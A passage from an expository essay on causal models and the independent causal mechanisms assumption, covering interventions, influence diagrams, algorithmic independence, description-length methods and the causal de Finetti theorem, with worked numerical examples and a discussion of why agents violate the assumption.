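# Independent causal mechanisms and weaker assumptions for models of agents

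## Causal graphs, mechanisms and interventions

A causal model is a mathematical description of a system that predicts what would happen if somebody changed part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the field to the 1920s and the American biologist Sewall Wright, and computer scientists, economists, epidemiologists and philosophers have since added to it. The model is a collection of rules, one for each variable, called mechanisms. A variable's mechanism fixes its value (or the probabilities of its values) given its direct causes.

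Dividing a system into parts is useful only if the parts can be treated separately, and most causal modelling assumes that they can. This assumption is usually harmless in a model of rain, sprinklers and wet grass. It is much less safe when the system contains an agent, such as a person, a firm or a trained AI system, because an agent chooses its behaviour based on how the rest of the system works. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker assumptions that allow for agents and still support useful inferences. Their proposals use a few ideas from causal modelling and decision theory.

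### Graphs and factorisation

A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a set of nodes joined by arrows, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. In a causal graph the nodes are variables, and an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. The textbook section *Probabilistic Causal Models* defines X as a direct cause of Y if intervening on X, while holding every other variable constant, can affect Y. For example, making it rain can create mud, but creating mud doesn't affect the rain. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and the variables that can be reached by following arrows from it are its descendants. Apparent loops, such as poverty and sickness causing each other, disappear once each variable refers to a specific time.

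*Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (Pearl, 2009) gives a standard example, which can be simplified to three variables: the season S (dry or wet), the sprinkler K (on or off) and the grass W (wet or not). The season affects the sprinkler, which runs more when the weather is dry, and the sprinkler affects the grass. The season also affects the grass through rain, but the simplified graph has no variable for rain, so it shows this effect as a direct arrow from S to W. The arrows are therefore S → K, K → W and S → W.

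A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values, eight of them here. The graph gives a way of writing it as a product, with one conditional distribution for each variable given its parents:

P(s, k, w) = P(s) · P(k | s) · P(w | s, k)

In general, the causal factorisation of P(x₁, …, xₙ) is the product over all i of P(xᵢ | paᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Xᵢ. In large graphs this saves a lot of work, because a full table for n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ entries, while each factor involves only a variable and its parents. It saves nothing with three variables that are all joined to one another. Other products are also correct. For example, P(w) · P(k | w) · P(s | k, w) gives the same eight numbers. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) that, unlike in these alternatives, each factor in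 the causal factorisation corresponds to a mechanism. P(k | s) describes the physical process by which the season affects the sprinkler. No process runs from wet grass back to the season, so P(s | k, w) describes only what an observer could infer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two seasons are equally likely, and the sprinkler runs with probability 0.8 on a dry-season day and 0.1 on a wet-season day. With the sprinkler on, the grass gets wet with probability 0.9 in either season. With it off, the probability is 0.1 in the dry season and 0.7 in the wet season. The grass is therefore wet on 73% of days.

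### Structural causal models

A structural causal model expresses the same system in equations. Each variable gets an assignment

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ are the parents of Xᵢ, fᵢ is a deterministic function and Uᵢ is a noise term, which stands for everything that affects Xᵢ and that the model leaves out. In Pearl's version of the sprinkler story the pavement is wet if it rains, or the sprinkler is on, or something unmodelled such as a broken pipe wets it, unless something else unmodelled, such as a plastic sheet, keeps it dry. The pipe and the sheet belong to the noise.

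In the usual models, the noise terms are independent of one another. Schölkopf and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that if two noise terms were correlated, another variable should explain the correlation, so the model would be missing a common cause.

If the noise variables are independent, an acyclic set of equations implies the factorisation above. For example, let the sprinkler's noise U be drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the function turn the sprinkler on when U is below 0.8 in the dry season and below 0.1 in the wet season. This reproduces P(k | s). So "mechanism" means the conditional distribution P(xᵢ | paᵢ) in graph notation, and the function fᵢ together with the distribution of Uᵢ in equation notation. The equations contain slightly more detail. A function that turned the sprinkler on when U was above 0.2 in the dry season and above 0.9 in the wet season would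 give the same probabilities. The two functions can give different results only for counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened on a particular day, with the same noise, had something been different. The conditional distributions are enough to predict the effects of interventions.

### Hard and soft interventions

A hard intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the system. Pearl writes do(K = off) for switching the sprinkler off, whatever the season. To work out its effect, delete the sprinkler's own factor from the product, put "off" wherever k appears in the others, and leave the rest alone:

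P(s, w | do(K = off)) = P(s) · P(w | s, off)

This intervention removes the arrow from season to sprinkler in the graph, since the season no longer affects whether the sprinkler runs. In the equations, it replaces the sprinkler's function with a constant. The grass is now wet with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 40%.

If we only observe that the sprinkler is off, that is evidence of the wet season, whose probability rises from 50% to about 82%. Rain is more likely in the wet season, so the chance of wet grass given this observation is about 59%. Someone who took this as the effect of switching the sprinkler off would overestimate the chance of wet grass, which would be only 40%. The main reason for having causal models is to distinguish between observing a variable's value and setting it.

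A soft intervention replaces a variable's mechanism without necessarily fixing the variable's value. Suppose the water company halves sprinkler use in the dry season and bans it in the wet season, so that the probability of the sprinkler being on becomes 0.4 in the dry season and 0 in the wet. The season still affects the sprinkler, but through a new P(k | s). Replacing the old factor with the new one and keeping the other two gives wet grass on 56% of days.

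Definitions of a soft intervention vary slightly. In *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), a soft intervention replaces a variable's function but keeps the same parents. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) also allows the parents to change. A hard intervention is then a special case of a soft one, in which the new mechanism has no parents and always gives the same value. The wider definition also covers a policy Pearl mentions, turning the sprinkler off whenever it rains, which adds an arrow from rain to sprinkler.

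Each of these calculations changed one factor and left the others unchanged, which probability theory does not require. Pearl justifies this with an assumption about the world called autonomy, which says that each parent–child relationship is a separate, stable physical mechanism that can be changed without changing the rest. This assumption is part of the definition of a causal Bayesian network, Pearl's name for a DAG that supports such calculations. The definition requires every P(xᵢ | paᵢ) to remain the same under all interventions that do not act on Xᵢ.

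### Reading independence off a graph

A graph also shows which variables carry information about which others. The test for this is d-separation (the d is for "directional"), which uses three patterns. All three occur in Pearl's full example, where rain and slippery pavement have their own nodes. Sprinkler → wet pavement → slippery pavement is a chain. The sprinkler is informative about slipperiness, but adds nothing once one knows that the pavement is wet. Rain ← season → sprinkler is a fork. Rain and sprinkler are correlated because they share a cause, and this connection vanishes once one knows the season. Rain → wet pavement ← sprinkler is a collider. This path carries no information until one learns that the pavement is wet or slippery, after which ruling out rain makes the sprinkler a more likely explanation. In general, a set of variables Z blocks a path if the path has a chain or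 fork whose middle node is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that factorises according to the graph. If Z leaves some path open, X and Y are dependent given Z in almost all such distributions, because independence would require the probabilities to cancel exactly.

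Independence alone does not always determine which causal graph is correct. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives an example with three variables, in which Y is b times X plus noise and W is c times Y plus noise. If all the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), the data fit the chain X → Y → W, the reversed chain X ← Y ← W and the fork X ← Y → W equally well. In all three, X and W are independent given Y. But raising X by one unit raises W by bc on average under the first graph and has no effect on W under the other two. More passively collected data cannot identify the correct graph without an intervention or a further assumption about the mechanisms.

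### Decisions, information and utility

An influence diagram is a DAG that marks which variables are involved in an agent's choice, whereas the graphs so far treat every variable alike. Decision nodes, usually drawn as rectangles, are variables that an agent sets. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, are variables that the agent values for their own sake. The remaining variables are chance nodes. Arrows into a decision node, called information links, show what the agent knows when it decides. If there is no arrow from the weather to the decision, the agent chooses without having seen the weather.

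Influence diagrams were developed to help people make hard decisions, and their arrows did not have to be causal. Everitt and colleagues require the arrows to be causal, call the result a causal influence diagram, and use it to predict how machine-learning systems that pursue an objective will behave. In one of their examples, a recommender system chooses posts (the decision), the posts affect the user's opinions (a chance node), and posts and opinions together affect the number of clicks (the utility). They ask whether such a system has an incentive to change the user's opinions in order to get more clicks.

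Unlike the other nodes, a decision node has no mechanism until the agent supplies one. This mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which maps what the agent observes to what it does. Hammond and colleagues write the rule as π(d | pa), a conditional distribution over actions given the values of the decision's parents, so an agent may also choose at random. An agent's decision rules together make up its policy. Once every decision has a rule, the diagram becomes an ordinary model with a complete factorisation, and one can calculate the agent's expected utility, which is the average of its total utility weighted by the probability of each outcome. An optimal policy maximises expected utility.

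The section *Sequential Decisions* of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* has an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent sees a weather forecast, but not the weather itself, and must decide whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.3. If it rains, the forecast is "rainy" with probability 0.6, "cloudy" with probability 0.25 and "sunny" with probability 0.15. If it stays dry, these probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Leaving the umbrella at home has a utility of 100 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Taking it has a utility of 20 if it stays dry and 70 if it rains.

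Always taking the umbrella gives an expected utility of 35, and never taking it gives 70. Taking it only when the forecast is "rainy" gives 77, and no other rule does better.

If the agent moves to a town where it rains with probability 0.6, and the forecast's accuracy and the utilities stay the same, the old rule has an expected utility of 62. Taking the umbrella on "cloudy" days as well gives 66.1 and is now the best rule. The change in the weather mechanism has therefore changed the decision rule of any agent that knows about the move and chooses well. The diagram has no arrow for this effect. Its information link from the forecast to the decision concerns the forecast's value on a given day, whereas the move changed the rule for responding to forecasts. Hammond and colleagues make the same criticism of influence diagrams in general, that agents' policies may depend on each other and on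 the probabilities that govern the game in ways the arrows don't show.

Pearl encounters this problem in economics. In a simple market model, one equation describes how much consumers buy at a given price and another describes how producers set the price. If a government fixes the price, the producers' equation no longer applies, and the consumers' equation should stay the same. But consumers who expect shortages may start hoarding, which changes their equation too. Pearl proposes modelling this change explicitly, by adding equations that determine the coefficients of the consumers' equation.

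The same doubt applies even to the sprinkler. A timer and an attentive gardener could produce identical probabilities for K in each season, and would then have the same causal graph and factorisation. If someone covers the lawn with a plastic sheet, which changes P(w | s, k), the timer carries on as before, but the gardener stops watering because the water would be wasted. The assumption of independent causal mechanisms rules out the gardener's response. We cannot tell whether a system's mechanisms can depend on one another from the arrows among its variables or the probabilities observed before such a change.

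## The two claims in the independent mechanisms assumption

The independent causal mechanisms (ICM) assumption rules out the gardener's response. Its standard wording, from Schölkopf and colleagues, is that the mechanisms behind a system's variables are "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other".

The independent mechanisms assumption contains two claims. The influence claim is that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and the information claim is that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, label the claims this way, but other papers still combine them. For example, *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) defines independence to mean that a change in one mechanism "does not inform or influence any other mechanism".

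The influence claim, which Pearl calls autonomy, is the older one. Schölkopf and colleagues trace it to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who assumed that changing one equation in a model leaves the others unchanged. They illustrate the general idea of independence, including the information claim, with eyesight. Someone looking at an object assumes that its shape has nothing to do with where they are standing. Some optical illusions break this assumption by arranging unconnected pieces so that they look like a single object from one exact spot. Researchers have made "tells us nothing" precise in several ways, some using data compression and others using probabilities over mechanisms, but the everyday meaning is enough to understand what the claim rules out.

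### Altitude and temperature

Schölkopf and colleagues' main example is a set of weather stations, each with an altitude A and an average annual temperature T. The two are correlated because altitude affects temperature, so the graph is A → T and the causal factorisation is P(a) · P(t | a). P(a) differs between Austria and Switzerland because their stations are at different altitudes. But P(t | a) should be nearly the same in both countries because it describes how the atmosphere works.

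Suppose, with invented numbers, that a high station is cold with probability 0.9 and a low one with probability 0.2. Half the stations are high in one country and a fifth in another. Then 55% of stations are cold in the first country and 34% in the second. The share of cold stations that are high is 82% in the first and 53% in the second, and the share of warm stations that are high is 11% and 3%. Someone who had factorised the data as P(t) · P(a | t) would have to relearn both factors for the second country, whereas with the causal factorisation they would only have to relearn the share of stations that are high.

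Both claims are plausible here. Moving every station 200 metres uphill would change P(a) without changing how air cools with height. And we can't learn the rate of cooling from a list of station altitudes without the temperatures. But the example depends on the choice of countries. P(t | a) would differ a great deal between Norway and Kenya, because latitude also affects temperature and the graph leaves it out. A mechanism is likely to stay the same from place to place only if the model includes the other causes that vary between the places.

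*A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2024) gives a similar example that is easier to experiment on. A child puts a ball on a sloping track at position X, and light barriers further along measure its speed Y. An older child tends to start the ball higher up, which changes P(x) alone. Moving the light barriers to a point where the ball has slowed down changes P(y | x) alone. Changing P(y) while keeping P(x | y) the same is much harder, because the child's behaviour and the barriers would both have to change in ways that match.

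They also describe a version of independence that falls between the two claims. In this version, knowing that P(x) has changed from one dataset to the next gives us no information about how P(y | x) has changed. This is a claim about information, but it concerns changes in the mechanisms rather than the mechanisms themselves.

### Other kinds of independence

ICM says that the mechanisms are independent, not the variables. Altitude and temperature, for example, are strongly correlated even though their mechanisms are unrelated. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that many variables in a causal graph will be dependent even if all the mechanisms are independent.

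The reverse can happen too. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen have an example in which X₁ affects X₃ both directly and through X₂:

X₂ := αX₁ + U₂

X₃ := βX₁ + γX₂ + U₃

Substituting the first equation into the second shows that raising X₁ by one unit raises X₃ by β + αγ. If α is 2, γ is 3 and β is −6, the direct effect and the effect through X₂ cancel, and X₁ and X₃ are independent. This could be a coincidence, or an engineer who wanted to shield X₃ from X₁ could have set β to −αγ. In the engineer's system, anyone who knew β and γ from the mechanism of X₃ could work out α, which belongs to the mechanism of X₂. So X₁ and X₃ are independent there even though the mechanisms of X₂ and X₃ depend on each other.

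Independence of the noise terms is easier to confuse with ICM. A noise term takes a new value every day, while a mechanism normally stays the same. If the noise terms are independent, knowing that something unmodelled switched the sprinkler on today doesn't help us infer whether a burst pipe also wet the grass. The attentive gardener can satisfy this condition and still violate ICM. As long as the gardener's whims are unrelated to burst pipes, the noise terms are independent both before and after somebody covers the lawn, even though covering it changes the gardener's rule.

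Schölkopf and colleagues treat independent noise as a special case of ICM. This makes sense if we think of the noise as determining which of several fixed rules applies on a given day. In the sprinkler model, a value of U below 0.1 gives the rule "on in either season". If U were correlated with the noise for the grass, we could infer something about which rule applied to the grass today from knowing which rule applied to the sprinkler.

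Recent papers differ on what follows from independent noise. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) describes it as capturing the independence of the mechanisms, and adds that changing one equation does not alter the other. The second statement doesn't follow from the first, as the gardener example shows. *Causal Inference* (2025) derives the independence of mechanisms from two assumptions, independent noise and autonomy. This is better, but autonomy is the same as the influence claim. The paper concludes only that each module stays the same when the distributions of other variables change, which leaves out the information claim. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) makes autonomy part of the meaning of a structural causal model and adds ICM as a further conjecture about nature, which at least makes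 clear that the information claim needs its own support.

Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that this is equivalent to the causal factorisation. The condition restricts a single joint distribution, but not how the factors relate to one another or what would happen to one if another changed. When there is an arrow between two variables, it rules out no joint distribution of them, so every joint distribution of altitude and temperature satisfies it under both A → T and T → A. ICM can still favour A → T, because only that factorisation has a factor that stays the same across the border.

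### One claim without the other

Suppose a gardening firm fits sprinkler timers on two neighbouring lawns. Each timer can be set to long or short. The firm's standard setting is equally likely to be long or short, and its fitters follow it nine times out of ten, independently for each timer. The second timer has a 50% chance of being set to long, but if we learn that the first is set to long, that chance rises to 82%.

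The information claim is therefore false of these timers, but the influence claim is true, because resetting one timer doesn't affect the other. This can happen whenever two mechanisms have a common designer, or when somebody makes one thing to fit another. For example, the shape of a key reveals a lot about the lock, but filing down the key doesn't change the lock.

The opposite case is more contrived. Suppose the owner of both lawns sets the first timer, then tosses a fair coin to decide whether the second gets the same setting or the opposite one. After that, a linkage flips the second timer whenever anyone flips the first. Changing the first mechanism therefore always changes the second. But because the coin was fair, someone who learns only that the first timer is set to long should still give the second a 50% chance of being set to long.

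This depends on an exact balance, much like the cancelling coefficients above. If the coin came up "same" 60% of the time, the first setting would be informative again. It also depends on what counts as knowing a mechanism. If independence is defined in terms of changes, the linked timers are not independent, because anyone who hears that the first timer has flipped can infer that the second has too. So neither claim strictly implies the other, but the information claim is harder to satisfy in practice, because it usually fails when the influence claim fails and often fails even when the influence claim holds.

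### The objection from similar mechanisms

Lange and Kording (2025) think the two claims should be separate principles. Their paper, *Causality in the human niche*, is about what machine learning can learn from how people reason about causes. They regard the influence claim as fundamental to the idea of an intervention, although they mention critics who doubt that we can always change one mechanism without changing others. They are much less keen on the information claim. In their version, each mechanism is an independent draw from a pool of possible mechanisms, so data about one don't help us learn about another.

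Their example is a person who walks into an unfamiliar, dimly lit room and wants to turn on the lights. They find a kind of push button they haven't seen before where they would expect a toggle switch. Most people would guess that the button works the lights, because they know what toggle switches do and a push button is similar. If the information claim were true of buttons and switches, experience with switches would be useless for guessing what the button does.

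Lange and Kording's explanation is that similar things often have a shared history. Living things have common ancestors, manufactured things descend from earlier technology, and the laws of physics apply to everything. People constantly rely on these similarities. For example, someone who knows that needles pop balloons can predict that a porcupine's quills will too, without having seen it happen. Lange and Kording also cite work in which building this kind of similarity into a causal learning method made it learn faster. They conclude that the information claim is often a poor assumption for a learner to make, whether or not it is true at some deeper level.

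One reply is that the mechanisms become independent once we take their shared background into account. Someone who knows that the gardening firm's standard setting is long should give the second timer a 90% chance of being on long, whatever the first is on, because the first timer was useful only as a clue to the standard. This resembles the earlier argument that if noise terms were correlated, the model would be missing a common cause, except that here the common cause acts on the mechanisms.

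I think a defender can make this reply work, but it concedes most of what Lange and Kording want.

A person in a dark room usually doesn't know the history of electrical fittings, so has to use old switches as evidence about new ones. Lange and Kording similarly object that even if every correlation in the universe may have a causal explanation, a learner often cannot observe the common cause.

Goyal and Bengio (2020) give a more ambitious reply in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*. They argue that if knowing one mechanism gives us information about another, we should restructure our representation until it no longer does. We would then represent the firm's standard setting as one piece of knowledge and each fitter's departure from it as another. Programmers do something similar when they replace two nearly identical stretches of code with a single function and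 call it twice.

This is good advice for storing knowledge, but it changes the assumption. ICM, as Schölkopf and colleagues state it, concerns the conditional distribution of each variable given its causes. The two timers' distributions still resemble each other, however we store them. The principle could also become impossible to test if every apparent counterexample is a reason to divide the system differently. Janzing and Garrido Mejia openly accept a version of this. In fields such as economics, where it is often unclear what would count as intervening on only one variable, they define causal structure so that each elementary action changes a single mechanism. Independence is then true by definition, and any disagreement is about which actions are elementary.

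A narrower version of ICM avoids the objection. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I* requires only that each mechanism be independent of the process that generates its parents. Similar light switches satisfy this version, because knowing how a switch works doesn't tell us how often people press it. The two timers also satisfy it, since neither causes the other.

Agents violate even the narrower version. In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella only when the forecast is "rainy" is the best rule if the probability of rain is between 16% and about 48%. Between 48% and about 84%, it is best to take it on "cloudy" days too. So if we know the utilities and the forecast's accuracy, and we see an agent with the best rule take its umbrella on "cloudy" days but not "sunny" ones, we can infer that the probability of rain is between about 48% and 84%. The rule carries information about this probability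 because the probability influenced the choice of rule. Conditioning on a shared background doesn't remove this dependence, because it runs directly from one mechanism to the other.

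## Measuring whether mechanisms share information

To say exactly when one mechanism contains no information about another, we need a measure of information. One measure, from computer science, compares the lengths of descriptions and in principle works on a single system. Another uses ordinary probability and needs data from many systems with the same causal graph.

### Four kinds of clinic

Suppose X is whether a patient has an infection and Y is whether a test comes back positive, so the graph is X → Y. In some clinics 20% of patients are infected, and in others 80%. The test's error rate is either 10% or 30%, and is the same for infected and healthy patients. Separate tosses of a fair coin determine each clinic's infection rate and error rate, so knowing one doesn't help us predict the other.

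In a clinic with the two lower rates, infected patients with positive tests make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of all patients, and healthy patients with positive tests make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. So 26% of tests are positive, and a patient with a positive test is infected with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. The same calculation gives the other three cases.

| P(X = 1) | Error rate | P(Y = 1) | P(X = 1 given Y = 1) |
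|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The two left-hand columns describe the causal factors, P(x) and P(y | x). If we learn that a clinic's infection rate is 20%, its error rate is still equally likely to be 10% or 30%.

The right-hand columns describe the backward factors, P(y) and P(x | y), which do share information. Each kind of clinic has a different proportion of positive tests, so someone who learns only that 26% of a clinic's tests are positive can work out which kind it is, and therefore that a positive test there means a 69% chance of infection.

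We can count this information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each causal factor takes one bit to specify, so the two factors take two bits in total. Each backward factor takes two bits because it depends on both coin tosses. Both backward factors use the same two bits, so describing them separately takes four bits instead of two.

The asymmetry can disappear in special cases. If half the patients in every clinic were infected, half the tests would be positive whatever the error rate, and a patient who tested positive would be infected with probability one minus the error rate. We could then learn nothing about P(x | y) from P(y), and the two directions would look alike.

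### Algorithmic independence

The Kolmogorov complexity K(s) of a string s is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints s and then stops. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the list itself. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string, so the equations below hold only up to a constant.

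The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is the number of bits saved by describing them together:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) use this quantity to decide when a resemblance needs a causal explanation. Suppose two people are each asked for a thousand binary digits and write down the same ones. This suggests that one copied from the other, unless the digits are the start of π. A short program can print those digits, so the two strings share very little information, and both people could easily have thought of π independently.

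Janzing and Schölkopf then treat the mechanisms themselves as things to describe. Their condition, which they credit to Lemeire and Dirkx, is that the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate shortest descriptions of the mechanisms:

K(P(x₁, …, xₙ)) = K(P(x₁ | pa₁)) + … + K(P(xₙ | paₙ))

This condition is called the algorithmic independence of conditionals. It is an exact version of the information claim, since it implies that knowing some mechanisms doesn't shorten the description of the rest. Janzing and Schölkopf reject any causal graph that violates it. If every graph violates it, they suspect that the graphs omit something, such as an unobserved common cause.

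A single clinic is too small for this definition, because the unknown constant is much larger than a few bits. But Janzing and Schölkopf use a construction equivalent to listing many clinics. For a thousand clinics, the infection rates take about 1,000 bits to describe and the error rates another 1,000. The shares of positive tests take about 2,000 bits, and so do the probabilities of infection given a test result. The total is about 2,000 bits in the causal direction and 4,000 in the other. They also prove that this two-to-one ratio is the largest possible. Both backward factors can be calculated from the joint distribution, so neither can be more complex than the joint distribution.

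Another of their examples has a cause with two values and a continuous effect. Suppose two machines make equal numbers of bolts, and the lengths of each machine's bolts follow a bell curve. The curves have the same width but different centres. In the causal direction the description is simple, because changing the machine just shifts the curve. In the other direction, P(length) has two humps, and P(machine | length) is an S-shaped curve that gives the probability that a bolt of a given length came from the second machine. The middle of the S has to lie exactly halfway between the humps, and its steepness has to match their distance and width. If somebody chose the S-shaped curve without looking at P(length), combining the two would almost never give a bell curve for each machine. Janzing and Schölkopf reject the idea that length causes machine because of this coincidence alone, even before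 they consider the alternative.

P(x) is like a source that emits values, and P(y | x) is like a machine that processes them. If we already know that X causes Y, any information the source and the machine share must come from a further causal link between their designs, such as a common engineer. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025), which traces anomalies through a causal graph, adds the mechanisms to the graph as extra nodes. No arrows point into these nodes, so nothing connects one mechanism to another.

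Whether two things share information also depends on what we already know. The genomes of two strangers have a lot in common because both people are human. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore measure shared information relative to background knowledge, such as what is typical of human genomes, and treat only similarities beyond that as a sign of closer kinship. This gives a precise form to the reply to Lange and Kording that similar light switches become independent once we take their history into account. But the researcher has to choose the background, and that choice can determine whether two mechanisms count as independent.

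Time series are a harder case because a process that follows the same rule at every step has the same mechanism at every step. Janzing and Schölkopf acknowledge that independence then "fails spectacularly". The narrower version of ICM, which only requires a mechanism to be independent of the process that generates its parents, also fails after the first step, because the same rule generated the parent. Janzing and Schölkopf keep only the claim that the starting point and the rule are independent. In a random walk, for example, the starting position is unrelated to the probability of stepping to the right. In reverse, the distribution of the final position depends on both the starting position and that probability. The rule for stepping backwards also depends on the starting position, so it shares information with the distribution of the final position.

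### Computable substitutes

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. To prove that a program is the shortest one that prints a string, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones, including those that are still running and might eventually print it. This would require solving the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program ever stops, which has no general solution. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) notes that lossless compression still provides an upper limit. A string's complexity is at most about the size of its zip file, but it may be lower by an unknown amount.

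The other difficulty is that nobody knows the true distribution. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) repeats an objection that it is hard to give the condition empirical content, because we can never determine a joint distribution completely. The true probabilities may also be absurdly complex. Even a biased coin has infinite complexity by this definition if its probability of heads is an uncomputable number.

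The usual substitute is the minimum description length principle. We choose a family of models and score each model by the number of bits needed to describe it plus the number needed to describe the data given the model. A complicated model lowers the second number but raises the first. To compare causal directions, we find the best pair of models for P(x) and P(y | x), then the best pair for P(y) and P(x | y), and choose the direction with the smaller total.

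This procedure describes data as well as mechanisms, whereas the original condition concerns mechanisms alone. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, show why the difference need not matter. If we could use ideal shortest programs and the true distributions, the expected total in the causal direction would be

K(P(x)) + K(P(y | x)) + H

where H is the entropy of the joint distribution, the average number of bits needed to record an observation when we know the distribution. The joint distribution is the same whichever way we factorise it, so H is the same in both directions and cancels. What remains is the comparison between the complexities of the mechanisms.

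This justifies adding the two lengths in principle, but not any particular program that does so. Real methods search a limited family, such as decision trees or a few types of curve, so a simple mechanism outside the family will look complicated.

Another substitute specifies in advance what a simple mechanism looks like, instead of measuring complexity. In an additive noise model, the effect is some function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. Suppose the cause is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and the effect is the cause plus noise that is also spread evenly between 0 and 10. The spread of the effect is then the same for every value of the cause, but the spread of the cause depends on the value of the effect. If the effect is 1, the cause must be between 0 and 1, but if the effect is 10, the cause could be anything from 0 to 10. So no additive noise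 model fits in the reverse direction. A researcher who doesn't know the causal direction can fit a curve both ways and see which way leaves errors unrelated to the input. This works for most functions and distributions, though not for linear functions with Gaussian variables, as in Ni's example.

### The causal de Finetti theorem

With data from many clinics, we can test the information claim without measuring complexity. The idea comes from a theorem about sequences whose order doesn't matter.

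A sequence of random variables is exchangeable if every reordering has the same probability. Independent draws from one fixed distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d., data) are exchangeable. So are the infection statuses of patients at a clinic of unknown type, even though one patient's status gives information about another's. Before we observe anyone, each patient has a 50% chance of being infected. If the first is infected, the clinic probably has a high infection rate, and the chance that the second is infected rises to 68%.

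In 1931 Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no variables has some hidden parameter, here the infection rate, and that the observations are i.i.d. given its value.

Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, extend this result to pairs (X₁, Y₁), (X₂, Y₂) and so on. Their theorem requires two things:

1. The infinite sequence of pairs is exchangeable.
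2. For every n, the effects Y₁, …, Yₙ are independent of the next cause Xₙ₊₁, given the causes X₁, …, Xₙ.

It then follows that there are two hidden parameters, θ and ψ, such that

P(x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ ∏ₙ p(yₙ | xₙ, ψ) p(xₙ | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ)

The parameter θ governs the mechanism of X, and ψ governs that of Y. The formula averages over θ and ψ separately, with weights μ and ν, so the two parameters are statistically independent. In the example, θ is the infection rate, and ψ consists of the probabilities that an infected patient and a healthy patient test positive. The general version has one parameter for each variable in a causal graph.

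Under the second condition, once we know whether the first n patients are infected, learning whether the next one is infected doesn't help us predict the first n test results. For example, if the first of two patients from a randomly chosen clinic is infected, their test is positive with probability 80%, the average of 90% and 70%. This is still 80% after we learn whether the second patient is infected, because the second patient's status is evidence only about the infection rate.

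In the backward direction, from test result to infection, a first patient who tests positive is infected with probability 80%. This rises to about 86% if the second patient also tests positive, and falls to about 72% if the second tests negative. The second result is evidence about the share of positive tests at the clinic, and that share is evidence about how likely a patient who tests positive is to be infected. So two patients per clinic are enough to tell the directions apart, provided that there are many clinics.

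Guo and colleagues tried this in a simulation very similar to the clinic example. In each environment, they drew the probability that X is 1 and the probability that Y differs from X independently from a continuous distribution, then generated two pairs of X and Y values. They varied the number of environments from 100 to 4,000 and repeated the experiment 100 times for each number. Accuracy rose to 100% as the number of environments grew. Larger graphs needed much more data. The researchers used 10,000 environments for graphs with three variables and 100,000 for graphs with four.

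The simulation satisfied the theorem's conditions by design, so it shows that the test works when mechanisms are independent, not that they usually are. The theorem lets us check whether θ and ψ are independent even though we can't observe them, because their independence is equivalent to the second condition, which involves only things we can observe. Janzing and Schölkopf had derived a similar condition for description lengths. They split a sample into two halves and showed that the causes in the first half shouldn't help to compress the effects in the second half once we know the causes in the second half.

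The test could not be used to identify the causal direction if every clinic had the same infection rate and error rate, because all the patients would be i.i.d. and the second condition would hold in both directions. Guo and colleagues prove the theorem for variables with finitely many values and only conjecture that it extends to continuous ones. Their method for finding graphs also assumes that there are no unobserved common causes.

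A failure of the condition is also hard to interpret. Suppose cities have both more infections and better tests than the countryside. Then θ and ψ are correlated, even though changing a clinic's infection rate would not affect its tests. They would also be correlated if clinics with many infections responded by buying better tests, which is the kind of dependence that agents create. The patients' data could look exactly the same in both cases, even though the influence claim is true in the first and false in the second.

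### Telling cause from effect

If mechanisms in the real world rarely share information, methods that assume this should be able to tell which of two correlated variables is the cause. To test this, Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, collected 100 pairs of variables from fields such as meteorology, biology and engineering. They thought the causal direction in each pair was clear from background knowledge, as with altitude and temperature. They used the 95 pairs in which both variables were single numbers, and gave less weight to pairs from the same dataset. Since there were 37 datasets, the benchmark was equivalent to only 37 independent pairs.

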